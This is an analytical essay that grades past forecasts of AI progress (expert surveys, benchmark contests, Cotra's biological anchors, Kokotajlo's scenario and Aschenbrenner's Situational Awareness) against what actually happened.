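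This matters for the 2061 forecast because the date of HLMI depends on the last task that machines learn to do. Faster progress in mathematics would bring HLMI closer if it also helped engineers build better robots, but it would not by itself enable machines to do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

Some of the best-known predictions from 2016 were much bolder than the survey's. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both periods have ended, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans, increasingly with help from AI.

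AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, counts this prediction as missed. It cites figures from the Neiman Institute, an American health-policy research group, showing that the number of radiologists rose about 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. There is also a shortage of radiologists. This is strong evidence against Hinton's advice, since following it would have made the shortage worse.

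The employment figures are weaker evidence about Hinton's claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists, because employment can grow even when a machine is better at part of a job. AI systems have matched or beaten radiologists in studies of particular tasks, such as finding certain cancers on scans. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and discuss the result with other doctors. Hinton later said that he had been speaking only about analysing images. Even for image analysis alone, five years was too short, because no system in 2021 could replace a radiologist across the full range of scans.

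Predictions about self-driving cars went wrong in a similar way. In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021. In September John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In October Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. None of this happened on time. In 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system, and Argo closed.

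Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, did open a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and has since expanded to several other American cities. A prediction that passengers would be able to hail a driverless taxi somewhere by 2021 would have been right. But Ford and Lyft had predicted a much larger change, and in 2026 people still drive most taxis in the United States.

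The researchers in the survey were more cautious than these executives, who were also promoting their own companies. They gave truck driving a 50% chance of becoming fully automatable by 2027. Among respondents asked to name a year for each probability, the median date for a 90% chance was 2036. In 2025 Aurora began delivering freight in Texas without a driver at the wheel. But full automation would also require trucks to handle snow, city streets and awkward loading yards at a lower cost than a human driver, so 2027 will probably be too early as well.

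## Forecasts made from 2020 to 2022 that have since come due

Several milestones in the 2016 survey were vague enough that people could disagree about whether AI had met them. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers asked forecasters more precise questions, such as what score the best AI system would have on a named test by a given date. Most of the forecasters underestimated AI's progress in language and mathematics.

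### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting website Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in videos and whether it can still recognise images altered to fool it.

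After the first year, Steinhardt compared the forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, but AI nearly reached that score three years early. The record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on the day the 12.7% forecast came due, and that forecast would have been too high if Google had published a day later.

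Some of the error might be due to the contest's small prizes, which averaged only about $20 per person for each question, and to Hypermind's website, which limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than the score already reached in June 2022.

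Forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, reported a best MATH score of 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the forecast he had published in July 2022. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did, but Hypermind's forecasters again set their range for MMLU far too low. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running programs, but this would not have counted even before the deadline, because the rules did not allow calculators.

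### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs LEAP, held a much larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they spent four months working through four stages and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

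The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
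| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The likelihood ratio for the Olympiad question is 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour. A reader who initially trusted both groups equally should now give the experts about 79% of the weight and the superforecasters 21%. The ratios for the other three questions are between 2.2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but the results are correlated, so the true combined ratio is probably much closer to the individual ones.

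Despite the experts' advantage on AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 tournament questions that have come due, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend. Experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. One possible explanation is that specialists expect faster progress in their own field than outsiders do. That would have helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen, even if they understood neither field better than the superforecasters did.

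### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had already disagreed about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano expected AI to develop fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps, and in November 2021 they looked for a question that would divide them and be settled soon. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the single hardest problem, and set out a rule for deciding which problem that was.

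In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. Only about 8% of human contestants win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Google's system earned 35 of the 42 points within the time limit, up from 28 a year earlier (Maginative, *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*). According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's system got the same score, solving every problem except the sixth.

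Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky's forecast beat his, but only by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, since both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem has held up better. In 2025 his rule for identifying that problem chose the sixth, which neither system solved. In 2024 it chose the third over the sixth because of their subjects, and Google's systems failed on the third. They did solve the sixth, which the fewest contestants had solved.

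By the time of the contest, a gold medal was also much less surprising than it would have been in 2021. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out beforehand that a specialised Google system had solved four of the six problems in 2024. A correct forecast made in early 2025 therefore deserves much less credit than one made in 2021.

### Cotra's biological anchors

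Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt to calculate a date for transformative AI in September 2020. Kurzweil and Bostrom had compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system in the first place, and when somebody could afford it. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate the computation needed for training from several biological comparisons, or "anchors". One is the amount a human brain performs while growing up. Another is the amount that the nervous systems of all animals performed over the course of evolution. Others start from an artificial network about as powerful as a brain, and vary how long it has to work on a task before it learns how well it did, from seconds to years. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility, which gave her a range of amounts with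 a probability for each.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce those amounts.
3. Project how much computation the largest AI developer will be able to buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
4. For each year, find the probability that the affordable amount is enough.

In an invented example, a developer in 2040 can afford 10³⁰ operations, after allowing for better algorithms, and the anchors together give a 35% chance that this is enough. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2040 is then 35%, though someone would still have to build it.

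Cotra's median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, mainly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She had originally imagined AI that could do nearly all scientific work, but now thought AI that could do most AI research would be enough, because it would soon produce AI that could do the rest. Such a system might also take less computing power to train, since a program can often be tested within seconds.

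Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by Scott Alexander, looks at which of Cotra's inputs were wrong. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the calculation. The important quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch's figures. Over six years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 2,200 and the second by about 1.5 million.

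The growth rate has a large effect on the date. If the growth rate is constant and effective compute has to increase by a factor F, the wait in years is

log F / log g

where g is the yearly growth factor. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude (F = 10¹²), the wait is 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counted from 2020, that gives 2042 or 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected the growth in spending to slow down.

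Most of the error was in the second step. Cotra was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, which was impressive before the boom in data centres. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She reduced this figure because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities a transformative system would need. Later researchers found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

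With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's version of the calculation gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach was sound and that one bad estimate spoiled the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Lin's earlier *Biological Anchors External Review* questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could reach AGI with any amount of computing power.

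Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that works on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the date. The stranger anchors therefore did little harm, but the remaining one could still be wrong. Reviewers can now check Cotra's growth rates against what happened, but the corrected date of 2030 also depends on how much computation a transformative system requires. That amount is still a guess, and nobody can check it until someone builds such a system.

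### Kokotajlo's story of the years to 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He tried to make it as realistic as he could but did not give a probability for each event.

| Year | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are entertaining but erratic, and have few important uses | Right: ChatGPT appeared in November |
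| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train; excitement is intense, but most new apps don't work yet | Mostly right: GPT-4 cost over $100 million |
| 2024 | Companies train nothing much bigger, and the excitement fades; the United States and China fight over chips with export controls | Mixed: excitement and investment kept growing, and the main export controls came in 2022 |
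| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Early: Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants that can act on a user's behalf finally arrive | Broadly right, especially for programming |

The story's most impressive forecast is about how AI would develop. Kokotajlo expected developers to train a large model on text and images, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to make it good at carrying out tasks. Developers have built today's agents in much this way, though they have relied more on programming and mathematics than on games like Diplomacy.

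Jonny Spicer reviewed Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024 one by one in a 2025 post and found more hits than misses. The AI 2027 website also credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing export controls and training runs that cost $100 million, though he is not a neutral judge of his own record. His predictions about politics were less accurate. He gave a large role to AI propaganda and censorship, and predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological territories. People use AI for propaganda, but it has not reshaped the internet nearly that much.

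Counting the correct predictions in a story is also an imprecise way to measure its accuracy, because the reviewer decides how to divide the text into predictions, and an easy one counts as much as a hard one. But Kokotajlo published the whole story more than a year before ChatGPT, and the correct predictions are specific enough that luck seems unlikely to explain most of them.

### Whether benchmark forecasts say anything about transformative AI

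Christiano had said in advance that an Olympiad gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. Some increase is reasonable, because anyone who calculates a date as Cotra did needs to know how fast AI is improving, and a forecaster who expected 13% on MATH and saw 50% had probably underestimated that speed. In Cotra's case, correcting the speed was enough to move the date by many years.

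The opposing argument is that benchmarks are too narrow. They use short questions with known answers, so developers can tell immediately when a system has improved and can train it on similar material. Running a laboratory or a company involves unclear goals, and the results may take months to appear. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. Systems have done so on both MATH and MMLU, but no change on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed.

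Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI progress. In Steinhardt's contest, the score on altered images was lower than they had expected. An Open Philanthropy analysis of Metaculus forecasts mentions a 2021 study of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

The tournament offers little help in deciding between these arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. But those estimates concerned risk rather than timing, and the short-term questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

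How much a surprising benchmark result should change a forecast depends on why the forecaster chose a late date. Someone who expected language models to improve slowly was wrong and should move the date much earlier. The MATH and Olympiad results are much less informative for a forecaster who already expected models to do well on exams but thought that robotics or long projects would hold AI back.

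A more direct test is due in 2030, when the tournament will resolve a question on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', while a no would be only about 1.1 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'.

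## How researchers' dates moved in the surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey of machine-learning researchers in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Over the four rounds, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2042. Most of that change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) also moved earlier after 2022, but was still 2098 in the latest round.

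### The four rounds

According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, almost all the questions in the 2022 survey were identical to those in the first, and the respondents had again published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML. In 2023 the team added four more publication venues, which greatly enlarged the sample. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the earlier dates.

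The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts' report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. Nearly a quarter of these came from people the team had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 to analyse.

| Asked | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for FAOL | Years away |
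|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Grace and colleagues' later paper gives slightly different figures for two of these dates, with 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey and 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey.

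*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that the expected wait for HLMI had become eight years shorter since 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date had moved only two years earlier. Over the same period, the expected date for FAOL moved 26 years later. The two dates have moved clearly in the same direction only since 2022.

### Every task in 2042, every job in 2098

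An occupation consists of tasks, and deciding how to combine them is a task too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It could come first, because many tasks aren't part of any occupation. Yet the surveys' forecasts for FAOL were 77, 105, 69 and 56 years later than those for HLMI. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, so such work doesn't explain the gap.

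Adamczewski, who re-analysed the 2023 survey in December 2024, published the answers as respondents gave them, before any curve-fitting. The table shows the medians.

| Question in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
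| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The typical respondent who named years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 90% chance of arriving within 50 years, while the typical respondent who estimated probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL) gave that a 10% chance in the same period.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning the wording changes the answer. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. The questions differed in two other ways that could have contributed to the gap.

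Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a researcher who feared a war or a ban on AI might give FAOL a later date. This can't explain much of the gap unless researchers thought such disruption very likely. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method, HLMI reaches a 50% chance in 2047, while FAOL reaches only 20% by 2051. If the two are the same event, disruption would need at least a 60% chance of preventing it from happening by 2051, since 20% is two fifths of 50%.

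The other difference is that, as in 2016, respondents considered particular occupations before giving a date for FAOL, which may have reminded them of the jobs hardest to automate. This explanation seems the most plausible, but it does not show which answer is better. The FAOL respondents may have given too much weight to one occupation that is hard to automate, or the HLMI respondents may have overlooked it.

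In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi found it hard to take seriously the idea that AI could do everything better than people, including AI research, yet go largely unused for several generations. Respondents had instructions to ignore adoption, so slow adoption should not explain the delay.

The gap makes either date misleading on its own. A writer can accurately quote 2042 to make AI sound close or 2098 to make it sound remote. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

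To address this, he combined the answers to both questions with equal weight. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single forecast is harder to quote selectively, but equal weighting assumes the two wordings are equally good, which nobody has shown. Quoting both dates seems safer because it shows readers how unsettled the researchers' views are.

### How the analysts combine the answers

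Adamczewski also combined the individual forecasts differently. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability for each year, whereas he takes the median. If three researchers give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 80% chance of arriving by 2040, the average is 31% and the median is 10%. In the 2023 data, the median is lower than the average in the early years and higher in later ones, so his combined forecast puts HLMI's arrival within a narrower range of dates.

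Neither method works well when people disagree completely. Adamczewski found that many respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and 2100 were close to zero, while many others were close to 100%. The published date of 2116 is therefore a compromise between two groups, and few people in either group would give that date themselves. Averaging the years would be worse, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which raised the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years.

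Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was an improvement, but he was much surer that charts should show the range of opinion. The shaded band in the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It is narrow because thousands of people replied, but their answers varied far more widely. In his combined forecast, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

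Fitting smooth curves to the answers matters less. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve raised to 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

The form of the question matters more, but it cannot explain the whole shift after 2022. Asking for probabilities by fixed years produces later dates, yet the 2023 respondents who were asked this way still put the 50% date for HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. AI Impacts also used both forms in each round.

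### Who answers

About one in five researchers replied in 2016, and one in ten did in 2024. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. Suppose half of all researchers give HLMI a 70% chance of arriving by 2047 and the other half give it 20%, so the true average is 45%. If 18% of the first group and 12% of the second reply, the overall response rate is 15%, but the first group makes up 60% of the sample and the survey's average would be 50%.

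A reader responding to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results, argued that the many researchers who are not very worried about AI risk may not have opened the survey. The same could be true of researchers who think human-level AI is too far away to be worth discussing.

Grace and colleagues tested for participation bias by comparing response rates in different groups of researchers, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. Like the team's 2016 comparison of seniority and citations, this is evidence against bias only in characteristics that the team could look up. Researchers who replied could still hold different opinions from those with the same seniority and number of citations who didn't.

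In 2022 and 2023, as in 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America. If the share of respondents from the Asian group rose, the combined date would move earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

If the bias in who replied were the same in every round, it would make all the dates wrong by a similar amount but would not create a trend. It could explain the shift after 2022 only if people who expected AI soon became more likely to reply, relative to everyone else. That is possible, since ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk made the subject much more prominent in 2023. But moving the date by 12 years would take a large change in who replied.

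The best-documented bias in the latest round probably works in the opposite direction, making the survey's date for HLMI too late. Portfolio reports that, according to the survey team, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers may well expect HLMI sooner than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found the academics more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. The sample was small and the question was not about dates, but the finding suggests that a survey with more company researchers would have put HLMI before 2042. If company researchers' share of the survey sample has been falling, the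 published series also understates how far opinion has moved.

### The 2019 survey and its repeat respondents

Each ESPAI round draws a new sample, so comparing rounds cannot show how many individuals have changed their minds. A survey between the first two rounds did question some of the first round's participants again. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent questions to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 replied. *Forecasting AI Progress*, their report on the survey, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

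Zhang's team used an easier definition of HLMI, based on the median paid worker, so its date implies a slightly more cautious view than the similar dates of 2061 and 2059 on either side of it. AI Impacts also warned that the changes in wording made many of the results hard to compare with its own.

The 49 people who had also answered in 2016 had moved their combined date back by 14 years. The group was too small to rule out chance, but the change suggests that individual researchers may have moved their dates a long way in both directions between 2016 and 2022, even though the combined date for all respondents barely changed. There is no comparable group of repeat respondents for the much larger shift that followed.

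### Why the dates moved most after ChatGPT

The shift between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked to name a year for each. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found would occur in about one in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and one in 200 for FAOL.

Some of the shift looks like a reaction to evidence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL, both drops of about 35%. The same proportional drop would barely change the dates of nearer events. A task six years away in 2022 would be about four years away in 2023, so its date would move from 2028 to 2027. The dates for the 32 tasks included in both surveys did move earlier, by an average of one year. These changes are roughly what one would expect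 if researchers had concluded that AI was advancing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

Researchers had reasons to expect AI to advance sooner. By June 2022, language models had far exceeded forecasters' expectations on MATH and MMLU, and GPT-4 was a clear advance on earlier models. The 2022 respondents had also forecast the narrower milestones less accurately than the 2016 group, so their dates needed correcting. Answers to some other questions hardly changed, which suggests that respondents weren't simply more excited or fearful about AI in general. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The average probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%.

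Other results suggest that researchers were also responding to the mood around them. The dates for 11 of the 32 tasks moved later between 2022 and 2023, which a general speed-up would not explain. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and found that 15 now had later dates, although HLMI had an earlier one. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were also later than in 2016. It is hard to see how machines could master every task sooner while taking longer to master most of the tasks compared.

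The timing is also odd because much of the relevant progress was visible before ChatGPT, especially to people who published at machine-learning conferences. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent text and simple code, in 2020, yet the date for HLMI moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. Researchers learned less about the technology from ChatGPT than the public did, though they did see how useful a language model could be to ordinary people.

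The best explanation seems to be that researchers responded late to real evidence. They probably changed their forecasts too little while language models were improving with relatively little attention, then caught up when everyone around them was discussing the subject. The shift may partly reflect mood and still be an improvement. The 2023 respondents gave several tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI agents in late 2026 can probably do both, so even the revised dates seem to have been a little late for programming.

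The survey also asked a question that depends less on people's feelings about a distant event: how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Someone who thought it had covered 40% of the distance in eight years would, at the same speed, need another 12. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This may be too long, because it assumes constant speed and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. But it may be too short as a forecast for AI that beats people at everything, because human-level performance in a researcher's own speciality is a lower standard.

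In the 2024 survey, the researchers' date moved earlier again, by five years to 2042. If researchers can foresee that they will give an earlier date next year, they should give it now, so a long run of moves in one direction would suggest that they are reacting too slowly, but two substantial moves are too few to establish that. Respondents gave the 2042 date in December 2024, seven months before AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Impacts published it nearly two years after they gave it.

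## The dated scenarios of 2024 and 2025: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

While the typical machine-learning researcher still put HLMI in the 2040s, two widely read scenarios said that AI might take over AI research in 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Five writers led by Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both include numbers for the years before 2027, and many of those numbers can now be checked.

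### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner (2024) had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, and he now runs an investment fund, so he gains if investors share his views.

He begins with effective compute, which Cotra had tried to project in 2020, and measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he adds up the gains from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, then estimates the gains for the four years after GPT-4.

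| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power for training | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

He adds the figures correctly, but his best guess is higher than his trends imply. He estimates that computing power and algorithms each contribute about 0.5 OOMs a year. Over four years, that adds up to 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000. Reaching his headline figure of 100,000 takes a fifth OOM, which would have to come from a training cluster nearer the top of his range or from faster progress in algorithms.

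Aschenbrenner concludes that people should expect a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That first jump was at least 4.5 OOMs, so his conclusion holds only in the upper half of his range for 2027. At the low end of 3 OOMs, the second jump would be at most two thirds as large as the first.

Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithms relied partly on work by Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 models to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over four years, that range gives between 1 and 2.9 OOMs, which is almost exactly his range. The study excluded improvements that developers make after the main training run, which he counts separately.

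He calls these later improvements "unhobbling", because he thinks they release abilities a model already has. Examples include letting a model reason step by step before answering and giving it tools such as a web browser. On agent tasks from METR, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the basic model to nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software.

Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could usefully produce a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months, an increase of 4 OOMs. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra computation during play had improved a program as much as 1 OOM of extra training. If language models followed the same rule, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would help as much as about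 3.3 OOMs of extra training, which he rounded to 3, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He offered no evidence that the rule would carry over from Hex to research.

### From the sum to AGI

Most of the judgement in Aschenbrenner's forecast lies in translating growth in effective compute into abilities. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size would produce something like an expert with a PhD. He admits the comparison is highly imperfect. Preschoolers learn to use unfamiliar objects and get along with other children, and GPT-2 could do neither. The scale therefore describes how impressive a model's answers are, but provides little evidence about whether the model can learn a job.

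Aschenbrenner defines AGI as an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says that the AI systems of 2027 could automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. That is a much stronger claim, because a system might be very good at writing and testing machine-learning code and still be a poor lawyer or manager.

He named ways the forecast could fail. Developers had already trained models on much of the useful text on the internet, and repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. If nobody found a way around this "data wall", progress could stall. He thought companies would find one, partly because AlphaGo had gone beyond human examples by playing against itself.

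Aschenbrenner concentrates so much probability on one decade because he thinks the number of OOMs AGI requires is uncertain and developers are passing through OOMs unusually fast. To illustrate with invented numbers, if AGI needed between 0 and 15 OOMs more than GPT-4, with every value equally likely, five OOMs by the end of 2027 would give a 33% chance of AGI by then, while three would give 20% and six 40%. He expects growth to slow sharply after the early 2030s, because companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets and chip designers will have used up the gains from specialising in AI.

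This is a reasonable argument for a higher chance of AGI in the 2020s than in the 2040s, but how high that chance is depends on how many OOMs are needed, which nobody knows. Aschenbrenner gives no percentage, but he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in one place and says "we are on course" for it in another. If 2027 passes without AGI, the first statement could still have been reasonable, but the second would be wrong.

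### The intelligence explosion and the government project

In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, AI companies use automated researchers to develop better algorithms. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. If algorithms normally improve by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, research that went ten times as fast would produce ten years of progress, or 5 orders of magnitude, in one year.

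The factor of ten is Aschenbrenner's judgement. He considers it conservative because it assumes that about a million times as much research effort speeds up progress only tenfold. The main limit is computing power, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models. He thinks automated researchers could get ten times as much out of each experiment by avoiding bugs, predicting results in advance and working at a small scale.

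His friend James Bradbury raised the good objection that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading companies. This may be because academics lack the companies' computers and do not know their methods. But the shortage of computers supports Bradbury's objection, because 100 million automated researchers would also have to share a limited number of them.

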